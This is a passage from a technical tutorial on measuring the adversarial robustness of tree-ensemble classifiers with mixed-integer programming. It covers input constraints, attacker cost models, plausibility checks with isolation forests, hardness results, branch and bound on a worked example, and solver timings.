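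The errors can be large. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a network intrusion detector whose input included the state of a connection, stored as a group of columns with a 1 in exactly one column and 0 in the rest. An attack designed for images put values as high as 247,739 into these columns.

The remedy is to add constraints to the program. Constraints can only remove candidates, so the minimum stays the same or rises. If every real input satisfies all the constraints, the optimum is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest real evasion, even if the list is incomplete. If a constraint also excludes some real inputs, the optimum may exceed that distance and make the model look more robust than it is.

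### Constraints on single features and categories

In the 2016 program, a threshold variable p is 1 when the new value lies below the threshold. Most rules about valid inputs can be written as short constraints on these variables.

| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of K categories applies | p1 + … + pK = K − 1, with one variable per category column |
| The feature cannot change | Every p of the feature keeps its original value |
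| The feature can only increase | p = 0 for every threshold at or below the original value |
| The feature is a whole number | Costs run to the nearest whole number in each interval; p_k = p_{k+1} if no whole number lies between the two thresholds |
| If yes-or-no feature a is 1, so is b | p_b ≤ p_a |

The category constraint comes from Kantchelian and colleagues. A column that holds 0 has p = 1, so K − 1 of the K variables must equal 1. The program needs a variable for every category, including any that no tree tests. Some encodings drop one category's column and represent that category with zeros in all the others. The variables for the K remaining columns must then sum to at least K − 1. Silva and colleagues' testing tool, AURORA, treats every all-zero group as invalid, although they acknowledge that such a group can be legitimate.

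Switching category changes two columns, so it adds 2 to an L0 or L1 distance. Giving these columns half the usual weight makes a switch count as one change.

Requiring a feature to be a whole number affects the costs as well as the choice of interval. If a count starts at 4 and must cross a threshold of 6.5, the smallest valid change is 3, to a count of 7, instead of 2.5. No count lies between thresholds of 6.2 and 6.8, and setting the variables for those two thresholds equal removes that interval.

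If x1 is fixed in the running example, its variables p1 and p2 both stay at 1. Because p1 is 1, C2 equals q2, and the ensemble's output, 5 − p1 − 3p2 − 3q1 − 2·C2, reduces to 1 − 3q1 − 2q2. This is positive only if q1 and q2 are both 0, so x2 has to rise to 12. The smallest L1 change increases from 5, at (9, 6), to 6, at (4, 12). The smallest L2 change increases from 4.47 to 6, and the smallest L0 change remains 1.

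If neither feature could increase, all four threshold variables would stay at 1 and the output at −4. The solver would then report that the program has no solution, which proves that no permitted change flips the class.

### Costs that depend on the feature and the direction

The standard distances charge the same for a unit of change in any feature, up or down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, argue that an attacker's costs are rarely so uniform. They place increases and decreases of each feature in one of four categories: negligible, low, medium or high cost. The category depends on, among other things, what the change costs in money, whether it disables part of the attack and how suspicious it looks. The total cost of an evasion is

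the sum over features of (w_up × increase + w_down × decrease).

One of their four sets of weights is 1, 2, 4 and infinity, from negligible to high cost.

These costs change only the interval costs c_i in the 2016 program. They add no variables, because each interval already implies a direction. If x1 starts at 7, tripling the weight on decreases changes its share of the objective from 2 + p1 − 2p2 to 2 + 3p1 − 2p2. An infinite weight is best handled by fixing variables to rule out that direction, since a huge coefficient can cause numerical errors in the solver. The costs also need not be proportional to distance. A fixed cost for changing a feature can be added to every interval except the original one.

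In the running example, doubling the cost of increasing x1 changes the optimal evasion from (9, 6) to (4, 12). The point (9, 6) now costs 10, (6, 10) costs 8, and (4, 12) still costs 6.

Chen, Wang and colleagues applied their cost model to a Twitter spam detector with 25 features. With the weights above, ordinary boosted trees had an average minimum evasion cost of 0.010 and a false positive rate of 0.89%. The best model trained with their method had a cost of 0.106 and a false positive rate of 4.09%. A model trained against uniform changes of up to 0.1 in every feature had a higher cost, 0.156, but it flagged 11.96% of legitimate tweets.

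The choice of costs also changed which model was more robust. Under L1, a model trained against uniform changes of up to 0.03 was harder to evade than one of the cost-aware models, at 0.046 against 0.032. With the weights 1, 2, 4 and infinity, the cost-aware model was harder to evade, at 0.099 against 0.080.

The four categories express relative difficulty, so a cost of 0.1 does not represent a sum of money. Monetary estimates are rare in this field. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 papers that propose new attacks, singles out one paper that measured success by how much the bank lost.

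### Sums and ratios

Suppose x1 and x2 are two parts of a fixed total, so x1 + x2 = 10. The point (9, 6) breaks this rule. Threshold variables alone cannot express the rule because they identify only a cell, not a point within it. OCEAN already contains the feature values, so Parmentier and Vidal can add such linear relations directly.

The 2016 program needs a new continuous variable, x1′, for the value of x1, and a constraint that keeps it in the chosen interval. If x1 ranges from 0 to 15, this constraint is

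9 − 6p1 − 3p2 ≤ x1′ ≤ 15 − 3p1 − 6p2.

The two sides give the lower and upper ends of the interval, because terms cancel as they do in the cost formula. If the upper end is a threshold, x1′ must stay slightly below it. With a similar constraint for x2′, the rule becomes x1′ + x2′ = 10.

The objective has to change too. The valid point (9, 1) is in the same cell as (9, 6), but its L1 distance from the input is 10 instead of 5. The precomputed costs are now only lower bounds, so the program has to calculate the distance using x1′, with a variable d1 that is at least x1′ − 4 and at least 4 − x1′. The old cost is worth keeping as an extra constraint, d1 ≥ 5 − 2p1 − 3p2, because the interval constraint alone gives a relaxation as loose as big-M. This rule doubles the minimum distance to 10, with the optimum at (9, 1).

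A constant limit on a ratio can also be written as a linear constraint if the denominator is positive. For example, x1/x2 ≤ 3 becomes x1 ≤ 3·x2. A ratio that is itself a feature is harder to handle. If a model uses a customer's total spending, number of payments and average payment, then the average times the number must equal the total. No linear constraint on the three features expresses this exactly. If the number of payments cannot change, the relation becomes linear. If the number can take only a few values, a binary variable for each value can enforce the matching linear relation, though this requires big-M constraints.

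### Dependencies that linear constraints cannot express

Some standard test datasets have many such dependencies. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes a credit-scoring dataset with 28 features and nine non-linear constraints. It also describes an intensive-care dataset with 186 features and 31 constraints, all of them linear.

One way to deal with a non-linear rule is to leave it out at first, solve the program and check whether the resulting cell contains any valid input. If it does not, a linear constraint can exclude that cell before the next attempt. For the cell that contains (9, 6), the constraint is

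p1 + p2 + (1 − q1) + (1 − q2) ≥ 1.

Each intermediate optimum is a valid lower bound, because the program still admits every real input. Any valid evasion found in a cell gives an upper bound. However, the solver may have to search very many cells.

Attacks on neural networks often reduce constraint violations without eliminating them. On credit-scoring data, the method in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) fooled a network about as often as a standard gradient attack did, and its constraint violation was roughly a tenth of the next-best method's. A row that almost satisfies an accounting identity is still invalid, so a tester should check the final row against the exact rule.

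The cost of changing one feature can also depend on changes to another. A person who earns a degree also gets older, so it makes little sense to assign separate costs to changes in education and age. Khouna and colleagues leave interdependent costs and causal models to future work.

Even a row that satisfies every known rule may not correspond to a usable input. A program file with those features may not exist, or the altered file may no longer do what its author wanted. Chen, Wang and colleagues expect higher-cost changes to break such requirements more often, but their cost model does not enforce them. Of the 53 papers in the 2025 review, 44 considered whether the altered inputs were feasible, 11 whether they were plausible and only six whether they kept their meaning. Some recent work still imposes few limits. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, allows its evasion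 attack to change every feature it retains.

### Excluding implausible inputs with an isolation forest

A row can satisfy every constraint and still be unlike any in the data, as with a 19-year-old who has four mortgages. An isolation forest is a common way to detect such outliers. Its trees split the data on random features at random thresholds. Isolating an unusual point takes fewer splits, so a short average path through the trees indicates an outlier.

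Because an isolation forest consists of trees, the program can encode it the same way it encodes the classifier. It gives each isolation tree leaf variables and the usual consistency constraints, and adds any new thresholds to the ordered chain for their feature. One linear constraint requires the average path length, H, to be at least a set value. Khouna and colleagues define a leaf's path length as its depth plus a correction if several training points ended there, since separating them would have taken more splits.

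The usual outlier score is 2^(−H/c), where H is the average path length and c depends on how many training points each tree received. Although the score is nonlinear in H, requiring it to be at most s is equivalent to the linear constraint H ≥ −c·log2(s). With 256 points per tree, c is about 10.2, so a cut-off of 0.55 requires an average path length of at least 8.8.

In the running example, a single isolation tree splits x1 at 8. One training point lies at or above 8, so its leaf has path length 1. Five lie below, and the correction raises their leaf's path length to about 3.3. The split adds a threshold variable s1, with p1 ≤ s1 ≤ p2, and the path length is 1 + 2.3·s1. Requiring a path length of at least 2 forces s1 to be 1, which keeps x1 below 8 and excludes (9, 6). The minimum L1 distance rises to 6, attained at both (6, 10) and (4, 12).

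Khouna and colleagues tested the constraint on ten datasets, using soft-voting forests of 100 trees with depth 5. For each target class, they trained an isolation forest of 100 trees on that class's examples and set the cut-off so that 10% of those examples counted as outliers. They ran both OCEAN and CPCF, their own exact method. Without the constraint, between 18% and 96% of the answers were plausible, depending on the dataset and solver. Adding it made all the answers plausible, but solving took longer. The table shows four of the datasets.

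| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint (CPCF, OCEAN) | CPCF, median seconds without and with | OCEAN, median seconds without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 18%, 18% | 1.6, 18.5 | 20.2, 78.5 |
| Breast cancer | 22%, 26% | 1.9, 16.5 | 7.2, 38.0 |
| Spambase | 50%, 50% | 11.6, 43.4 | 61.9, 106.7 |
| Adult (census) | 96%, 96% | 4.6, 10.9 | 10.3, 27.0 |

The 100% figure is guaranteed because the same isolation forest supplies both the constraint and the plausibility score, so it isn't evidence that a domain expert would find the answers believable. The two exact methods differ slightly on some datasets, probably because several answers are equally close and only some of them are plausible.

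In Parmentier and Vidal's earlier experiments, the effect on distance varied widely between datasets. The average minimum cost rose from 0.03 to 0.56 on credit-default data but stayed at 0.02 on Spambase. None of the unconstrained answers were plausible on the credit data and all of them were on Spambase, whereas CPCF's figures for the same datasets were 70% and 50%. The studies used different models and measured path length differently, so a plausibility rate is hard to interpret without the details of the isolation forest used to calculate it.

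With the 10% cut-off, the constraint rejects about one in ten real training examples of the target class, so a robustness distance measured with it is not a lower bound for all real inputs. A tester who uses the constraint should also report the distance without it.

### How much constraints change measured robustness

An experiment by Silva and colleagues shows how easily a test can overstate or understate the share of predictions an attack can change. Their intrusion detector was a CatBoost boosted-tree model with four features, two of them categorical, and an accuracy of 99.74%. They ran several attacks on 1,000 records. Two attacks designed for images changed 81.8% and 68.8% of the predictions, mostly with impossible rows. When the researchers made the rows valid by rounding counts and keeping one category per group, the rates fell to 42.9% and 9.4%.

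The low rates reflected weak searches rather than a robust model. The researchers applied the constraints only after each attack had finished, so the attacks never searched among valid rows. A method built for tabular data searched among valid rows and changed 89.2% of the predictions. Neither image attack changed as many even without constraints, when it could have used any of the same valid evasions. AURORA's worst-case robustness score, which discounts implausible rows, was 73 out of 100 with the original image attacks and 13 with the methods adapted to tabular data.

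The experiment covers one model on one dataset, with constraints only on categories and whole numbers. The most successful method typically changed a row by about as much as switching one category would. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work, so their results do not show whether network traffic could produce such a row, or whether that traffic would still work as an attack.

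## Why solving to optimality is expensive

A solver may take from a hundredth of a second to more than a day to find r* for a single input. No reformulation can remove the risk of long solve times for every model, because the problem is NP-complete. The time for a particular model depends on the solver's search, and especially on how far the LP relaxation's optimal value is below the true minimum.

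### Turning a logic formula into trees

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no method can find evasions quickly for every tree ensemble unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables with "or", and some of the variables may be negated. The task is to find values that make every clause true. A formula with two clauses is enough to show the construction:

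(a or not b or c) and (not a or b or c).

Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if its value is at least 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree. The first clause is false in only one case, when a is false, b is true and c is false, so its tree tests the three features in turn:

- If a is at least 0.5, the tree gives +1.
- Otherwise, if b is below 0.5, it gives +1.
- Otherwise, if c is at least 0.5, it gives +1.
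- Otherwise, it gives −2.

The penalty for a false clause equals the number of clauses. With two clauses, the sum is 2 if both are true and −2 + 1 = −1 if one is false. With m clauses, the sum is m if all are true and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any is false. The ensemble therefore predicts the positive class exactly when the whole formula is true.

The input (0, 1, 0) makes the first clause false, so it belongs to the negative class. It has an evasion if and only if some values satisfy the formula. In this example, (1, 1, 0) does. A method that always found an evasion quickly, even with hundreds of clauses, would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This argument doesn't depend on how distance is measured, so it applies to all four distances.

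Unlike in this construction, some evasion is usually easy to find for a trained classifier, since any training example that the model assigns to the other class is one. The hard part is ruling out closer evasions, which in the worst case is no easier than deciding whether the construction has any evasion at all. Suppose we add a tree to the construction that outputs a large positive value when an extra feature, currently 0, reaches 10. An evasion then always exists at distance 10, but one exists within L-infinity distance 1 only if the formula has a solution.

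All this concerns the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles produced by ordinary training may still be easy to evade in practice.

### Which cases are easy

The difficulty depends on the shape of the trees and on the distance. "Polynomial" in the table means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The large-spread ensembles in two rows are trained to keep the thresholds of different trees far apart.

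| Model | L-infinity | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Many trees with one split each | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Large-spread, majority vote | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread, boosted | linear | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Unrestricted ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For a single tree, Chen and colleagues compute the distance from the input to every leaf box and keep the nearest box with a different class. In Tree C of the running example, the input (4, 6) lies in the −1 leaf. The +2 leaf begins 2 away, at x1 = 6, and the +1 leaf begins 6 away, at x2 = 12. If Tree C were the whole model, r* would therefore be 2 under L1, L2 and L-infinity. Chen and colleagues worked with L-infinity, and *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended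 the method to the other distances.

The simplest ensembles are made of trees with one split, called decision stumps. Each stump tests one feature, so the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Under L-infinity, every feature can move by up to ε independently of the others, so one can pick the worst value for each feature separately. Wang and colleagues credit this result to Andriushchenko and Hein (2019). Under L0, Wang and colleagues rank the features by how much each can shift the output and change the most damaging ones first.

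Under L1 and L2, the features share a budget, and dividing it among them is the knapsack problem of choosing items whose total value reaches a target without exceeding a weight limit. Wang and colleagues turn each item into a stump on its own feature. Crossing the stump's threshold uses an amount of the budget equal to the item's weight and lowers the model's score by the item's value.

Suppose the score is 12 and three stumps have thresholds at distances 5, 4 and 4. Crossing them lowers the score by 10, 7 and 7. With an L1 budget of 8, crossing the first stump's threshold lowers the score most per unit of distance, but it leaves a score of 2 and too little budget to cross either of the others. Crossing the other two instead brings the score to −2 and flips the class. A method that always takes the most efficient step would miss this evasion.

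Deeper trees make even L-infinity hard, because a leaf can depend on several features at once. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that an exact check needs at most

min(n^K, (2Kn)^d)

steps, up to constant factors. The first term counts the ways to pick one leaf per tree. The second limits how many different groups of leaf boxes can overlap in d dimensions, which is what their clique algorithm exploits. With 100 trees of 32 leaves, the first term is about 10^150. The second is only 41 million for two features, but it is already about 10^38 for ten. The problem is therefore polynomial for any fixed number of features, though in practice this guarantee helps only when there are very few of them.

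### Ensembles trained to be easy to verify

One response to these results is to change the models. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) finds that trees are hard to analyse separately when they split the same feature at thresholds close enough for an attacker to reach both from one input. Suppose three trees split one feature at 10, 12 and 17, the input's value is 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2 in either direction. Going below 10 changes the first tree's vote and going above 12 changes the second's, but no value does both. The thresholds 12 and 17 never conflict in this way, because they are 5 apart and the attacker's range is only 4 wide, so no input has both within reach.

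An ensemble is large-spread for a budget k if any two thresholds that different trees apply to the same feature are more than 2k apart. For a given input, each feature can then affect at most one tree's output. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and can be combined without undoing one another. In the running example, thresholds from different trees are 3 apart on x1 and 2 apart on x2, so the ensemble is large-spread only for budgets below 1.

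If the trees decide by majority vote, verification is now simple. The algorithm finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by distance, and combines just enough of the smallest to win the vote, for example 51 out of 101. If the combined change is within k, it is an evasion; otherwise, none exists within k. The running time is proportional to N + m log m for m trees with N nodes in total.

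Boosted trees complicate verification because they contribute different amounts to the sum. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that L-infinity remains easy, because adding up the effects of the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree takes linear time. Under L0, L1 and L2, the attacker has to choose which trees' outputs to change within a limited budget, which is again a knapsack problem, and the paper proves that verification is still NP-hard. Its algorithm for these three norms fills in a table with one column for each possible value of the budget. This is fast for L0, where the budget is a handful of features. For L1 and L2, it requires distances with few decimal places, or rounding that may raise false alarms but misses no evasion.

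Picking a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is itself NP-hard. In the 2023 experiments, selection alone also failed, because any two trees of an ordinary forest had thresholds too close together. Calzavara and colleagues therefore also move the thresholds apart at random until the large-spread condition holds. For boosting, the 2024 method prevents each new tree from using thresholds too close to those of earlier trees.

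Large-spread models lost little accuracy on the three datasets in the 2024 paper. They lost none under L-infinity and at most three percentage points under L0 and L1, with the largest loss on the Webspam data. To compare verification times, Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same size. For 500 Webspam inputs under L0, the 2016 program took 902 seconds on the ordinary model, while their algorithm took 2 seconds on the large-spread one.

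None of this helps someone measuring an existing model. The method also requires fixing the budget k before training. If r* is larger than k, the method proves this but does not find r*.

### Branch and bound on the running example

For an ordinary ensemble, the solver has to search, using branch and bound. It first solves the LP relaxation of the whole problem. If a variable that should be 0 or 1 comes out as a fraction, the solver creates two subproblems, or nodes, with the variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and solves the relaxation of each.

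For the running example under L1, the first relaxation has an optimum of 3, with p1 = 0, p2 = 2/3 and q1 = q2 = 1. This solution crosses the threshold x1 = 6 completely, which adds 2 to the distance, and the threshold x1 = 9 by one third, which adds 1. Tree A then has a third of its weight on the +1 leaf, just enough to raise the sum to zero. No actual input can partly cross a threshold, but 3 is still a valid lower bound on r*. The solver branches on p2 because it is the only variable with a fractional value.

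| Node | Variables fixed | Relaxation | Fraction | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 | p2 = 2/3 | branch on p2 |
| 2 | p2 = 0 | 5 | none | keep (9, 6) as the incumbent |
| 3 | p2 = 1 | 3.33 | q1 = 2/3 | branch on q1 |
| 4 | p2 = 1, q1 = 1 | no solution | | discard |
| 5 | p2 = 1, q1 = 0 | 4.67 | p1 = 2/3 | branch on p1 |
| 6 | p2 = 1, q1 = 0, p1 = 0 | 6 | none | discard, worse than 5 |
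| 7 | p2 = 1, q1 = 0, p1 = 1 | 5 | q2 = 1/2 | discard, cannot beat 5 |

Node 4 has no solution because it keeps x1 below 9 and x2 below 10, and the sum in that region is at most −1. Node 6 gives the evasion (6, 10), which is valid but farther away than the incumbent. The solution at node 7 still contains a fraction, but a relaxation never overestimates the minimum distance, so no evasion in that part of the search can be closer than 5.

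The solver finds the optimal evasion at node 2 and uses the other five nodes to prove that no better one exists. The lower bound on r* is the smallest relaxation value among the nodes still open, or the incumbent's distance if that is smaller. This bound rises from 3 to 3.33, then to 4.67 and finally to 5. If time ran out after node 3, the solver would report that r* is between 3.33 and 5.

All the coefficients in this objective are whole numbers, so every valid distance is a whole number. A solver that detects this can round the lower bound of 4.67 up to 5 and finish after five nodes. Thresholds in trained models rarely produce whole-number coefficients, so solvers usually can't round this way.

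Solving seven linear programs is hardly better than listing nine cells. The method is useful for larger ensembles, where discarding one node can eliminate a very large number of cells.

### How weak relaxations multiply the nodes

A solver can discard a node only if the node has no solution or its relaxation value is no better than the incumbent's value. Any node with a relaxation value below r* therefore needs more branching, even if the solver already has the optimal evasion. A weaker relaxation leaves more such nodes to branch on.

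With the big-M formulation described earlier and M = 100, the first relaxation of the running example has a value of 0 instead of 3. If the solver branches in the same order, node 3 also has a relaxation value of 0, and nodes 5 and 7 have a value of 4. Node 7's value no longer reaches 5, so the solver must branch there on q2 as well, and the search takes at least nine nodes instead of seven.

The number of nodes can double with each variable the solver branches on. If it has to fix 20 variables along every path before the relaxation's bound reaches the incumbent's objective value, the search tree can have about a million leaves, and with 30 variables it can have about a billion.

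Even with the tighter 2016 program, a solver starts from a lower bound far below the true distance r* on real models. Chen and colleagues solved the program's LP relaxation under L-infinity for boosted trees on nine datasets. The average relaxation value was about 12% to 31% of the average r* for ordinary models and about 4% to 31% for robustly trained models.

Solving time depends on both the number of nodes and the linear program solved at each one, which may be huge. In the same experiments, the relaxation alone took an average of 50 minutes per input on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, while the full program took 68. For such a model, solving the linear programs faster or shrinking them may help as much as better branching.

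### Solving times from 2016 to 2020

The broadest set of timings for the 2016 program comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran it in 2020 with the commercial solver Gurobi on 20 threads. The table gives the average time per input for seven of their datasets. The tree counts and depths are for the standard models.

| Dataset | Features | Trees, depth | Boosted, L-infinity | Boosted, L2 | Robust boosted, L-infinity | Forest, L-infinity |
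|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4, 6 | 0.013 s | 0.011 s | 0.010 s | 0.008 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 1,000, 4 | 28.7 s | 2.5 s | 177 s | 0.3 s |
| Webspam | 254 | 100, 8 | 27.5 s | 3.2 s | 129 s | 2.6 s |
| All ten digits | 784 | 400, 8 | 6 min | 32.5 s | 20 min | 21.4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 400, 8 | 15 min | 49.3 s | 74 min | 34.1 s |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 54 | 160, 8 | 10 min | 4 min | 14 min | 72.2 s |
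| HIGGS | 28 | 300, 8 | 52 min | 13 min | 73 min | 20.9 s |

These times are too old to show how long a solver needs today. Exact methods from 2026 take seconds on many forests of 100 trees. The columns can still be compared with each other, because the program and the solver were the same throughout.

On every model except the smallest, L-infinity took between 2.5 and 18 times as long as L2. This is probably because the variable u measures only the largest change, so the relaxation can partially cross many thresholds without increasing u until the partial crossings add up to a flip. Even in the running example, which has only two features, the first relaxation under L-infinity is 1.75, or 44% of the true value of 4, compared with 60% under L1. Checking a fixed radius, as described earlier, does not require u.

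The averages also depend on which inputs the experimenters pick. Zhang and colleagues report two averages for each robustly trained model, from samples of different sizes. These are 74 and 29 minutes for Fashion-MNIST, and 73 and 45 minutes for HIGGS. If two models' averages differ by less than a factor of about two or three, the difference may therefore be due to the choice of inputs.

The hardest case on record from this period is an older experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues. They hardened their boosted digit classifier by adding evasions to the training data in each of 1,000 rounds. When they tried to compute r* for the hardened model, the solver was still expanding nodes after a day on a six-core machine. They then gave the solver a starting solution from a fast heuristic and reported the best evasion it found within an hour.

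Those reported distances are upper bounds on r*. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, the hardened model had clearly lower values than the original, and its true r* cannot be higher than these, so hardening made it easier to evade under these distances. Under L0, it appeared to be the most robust model in the study, but that result is less secure because a longer search might have found evasions that change fewer pixels.

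### What makes a model hard

The size of the ensemble affects solving time most. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran the 2016 program with the open-source solver SCIP on random forests of 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. For each forest, they searched for the radius at which about 10% of the correct predictions would flip. Solving time grew steeply with both the number of trees and their depth. They describe the growth as exponential or as a large polynomial, but the range of sizes is too narrow to tell which. Using a tenth of the trees cut the time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

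The number of distinct thresholds is a better measure of size than the number of trees, because each distinct threshold adds a binary variable. How the thresholds are distributed over the features may matter too. The HIGGS model has at most 76,500 splits and the Fashion-MNIST model at most 102,000, yet HIGGS took more than three times as long. Its splits fall on only 28 features, so it can have up to 2,700 thresholds per feature on average, compared with 130 for Fashion-MNIST. But these are only two models, which also differ in other ways, and nobody seems to have varied the number of thresholds while holding everything else fixed.

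In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, robust training raised solving times by a factor of roughly two to six for the three image datasets and Webspam. Solving times showed no clear change for Covtype and HIGGS, and they fell for the smallest models. The four models that became harder to solve also had the largest increases in average r*, by a factor of nearly five or more. On the other datasets, average r* roughly doubled at most. This fits how the search works, because when the nearest evasion is farther away, more cells lie closer to the input than that evasion, and the solver has to rule out all of them.

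Gerlach and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. In a second experiment, instead of computing r*, they tested all models on a given dataset at the same radius, so a larger r* did not enlarge the region to search. Ordinary forests and two kinds of robustly trained forest then took about the same time.

The hardened model from 2016 is weaker evidence about robust training than it seems, because its size alone could account for much of the extra solving time. To keep its error rate acceptable, Kantchelian and colleagues had to increase the maximum depth from 4 to 6, which raises the limit on splits per tree from 15 to 63. The hardened model may therefore have been about four times as large as the original.

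### Why studies disagree about forests and boosted trees

In the 2020 timings, random forests took far less time than boosted trees. On HIGGS, the forest took 21 seconds and the boosted model took 52 minutes, though both had 300 trees and the same depth limit. Gerlach and colleagues found the opposite on their six datasets, where most kinds of forest took about ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted trees. They used the same program, but their experiments differ from the 2020 ones in at least three ways that could reverse the ranking.

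Zhang and colleagues gave forests and boosted models the same number of trees and the same depth on most datasets. Gerlach and colleagues tuned each kind of model separately for accuracy and robustness, so the sizes differed. They say it is unclear how much of the gap the difference in size explains, but they doubt it explains all of it.

The models may also have differed in quality. The boosted trees in the 2025 study were often less accurate than the forests, and on a fraud-detection dataset some of them seem to have gained robustness by mostly predicting the more common class, which makes a model easy to verify. The 2020 forests could also have been unusually easy to verify because XGBoost's forest mode trained each tree on 80% of the data, and trees grown from such similar samples may share many thresholds and therefore binary variables. Neither study reports the number of distinct thresholds,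 which would help explain the difference.

The two studies also timed different tasks. The 2020 times are for finding r*, whereas the 2025 times are for deciding whether an evasion exists within a small fixed radius. The second task can end early, and it involves few thresholds if the radius is small.

So neither ranking carries over to a new model. Someone planning a measurement can learn more by running the solver on a few dozen inputs with a time limit, recording how long each takes and how many remain unsolved. Calzavara and colleagues did this with a limit of 10 seconds per input. On their best ordinary boosted model for Webspam, the 2016 program ran out of time on more than 90% of inputs under L0, so they reported no robustness figure for that case.

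## Getting exact answers faster

If the solver times out on many inputs, several methods can speed up the search and still prove that the change found is the smallest. The easiest methods change the mixed-integer program but keep the solver. Others use a different kind of solver, or do part of the work once per model instead of once per input.

### Making the program smaller and tighter

The first thing to check is how the software creates its binary variables. Kantchelian and colleagues use one variable for all logically equivalent splits. Giving every split its own variable can make the program much larger for no benefit. Thresholds of 6.2 and 6.8 are equivalent if the feature takes only whole numbers. On a continuous feature, even 6.20 and 6.21 are not equivalent, and merging them would change the model, so the solver would find the exact answer for a different model.

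The next step is to use any known evasion, even just the nearest training example with a different prediction, to remove leaves that are too far away to matter. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, each feature in a closer evasion must change by less than the known evasion's total distance. Suppose a quick search on the running example finds (9, 6), at L1 distance 5. A closer evasion must have x1 below 9 and x2 below 11, which fixes p2 and q2 at 1 and removes the leaves A2 and C3. Tree A then always gives −2, and only p1 and q1 remain undecided. If the reduced program has no solution closer than 5, then r* is 5.

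A starting evasion farther from the input fixes fewer variables. For example, (4, 12), at distance 6, fixes only q2. L0 distance counts how many features change, regardless of how far each one moves, so distant thresholds have to stay. One can still remove any leaf that requires changing at least as many features as the known evasion does.

The known evasion can also serve as the solver's starting solution, called a warm start. The solver then has an incumbent from the beginning and can discard every node whose relaxation is no better. But a warm start does not raise the relaxations. In the running example it saves no nodes, because the solver finds (9, 6) at its second node anyway and spends the rest of the search proving that point optimal.

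Warm starts help most when the solver is slow to find good evasions or will probably run out of time, as with the hardened digit model from 2016. The heuristic that supplied the starting solutions for that model minimises only L0. Any evasion it finds is still a valid starting solution under other distances, though it may be far from the best one.

Another option is to tighten the flip constraint, which requires the sum of the leaf values to be at least 0. In the example, all the leaf values are whole numbers and no cell has a sum of 0, so every evasion has a sum of at least 1. Requiring a sum of at least 1 keeps all the evasions and excludes some of the fractional solutions. In the first relaxation under L1, the solver could flip the class by crossing the threshold x1 = 9 by one third. With the tighter constraint, it has to cross the threshold by two thirds, and the relaxation's optimal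 value rises from 3 to 4.

How much this helps depends on the leaf values. In a hard-voting forest with 100 trees and two classes, where each vote counts as +1 or −1, the sum is always even, so any positive sum is at least 2. In boosted trees, the leaf values have many decimal places and their sums can be very close to zero, so there is rarely a useful gap between zero and the smallest positive sum. Finding the smallest attainable positive sum is itself a hard search, but any positive number that is provably no larger than that sum also works. A number that is too large would exclude real evasions and make the model look more robust than it is.

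The table shows what these changes do to the L1 search in the running example.

| Change | First relaxation | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| Start from (9, 6) | 3 | 7 |
| Start from (9, 6) and remove what is out of reach | 3.33 | 5 |
| Require a sum of at least 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Start from (9, 6), remove what is out of reach and require a sum of at least 1 | 4.67 | 3 |

If the solver still cannot finish, one can instead check whether there is an evasion inside a fixed radius, which Gerlach and colleagues describe as potentially much easier than finding the smallest evasion. The minimisation program can do this check if the solver stops as soon as its lower bound reaches the radius or it finds an evasion inside. The solver needs five nodes to show that the example has no L1 evasion closer than 4 when it uses the original program. With the tighter flip constraint, the first relaxation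 already gives a bound of 4, so no branching is needed. This result is as certain as r* = 5, but it gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest evasion.

### Testing many inputs on one model

A robustness measurement usually covers hundreds or thousands of inputs to the same model. In the 2016 program, only the distance coefficients and the direction of the flip constraint depend on the input, so one can build the program once and replace just those parts for each input.

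Cascioli and colleagues use the evasions found for earlier inputs to speed up the search on later inputs. They noticed that evasions of a given model tend to change the same few features. Among 10,000 evasions on each of two datasets, handwritten digits and Webspam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions.

Their method first uses the full model to search for evasions of 100 inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It then selects the 5% of features that change most often and tests a search restricted to them on another 100 inputs. If the restricted search misses an evasion for more than about 15 of these inputs, the method tries 10%, then 20% and 30%, with a new batch each time, and uses 40% if all of these fail. Passing the test gives 90% confidence that the true rate of missed evasions is below 25%.

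For every later input, the method holds the unselected features at their current values and prunes the branches that become unreachable. If only x2 may change in the running example, Tree A shrinks to the constant −2 and Tree C loses its +2 leaf. The pruned ensemble gives the same output as the full one wherever the unselected features keep their values, so any evasion the search finds also works on the full ensemble. If the search finds none, an evasion that changes other features may still exist, so the method falls back to the full search whenever the pruned search fails or runs out of time.

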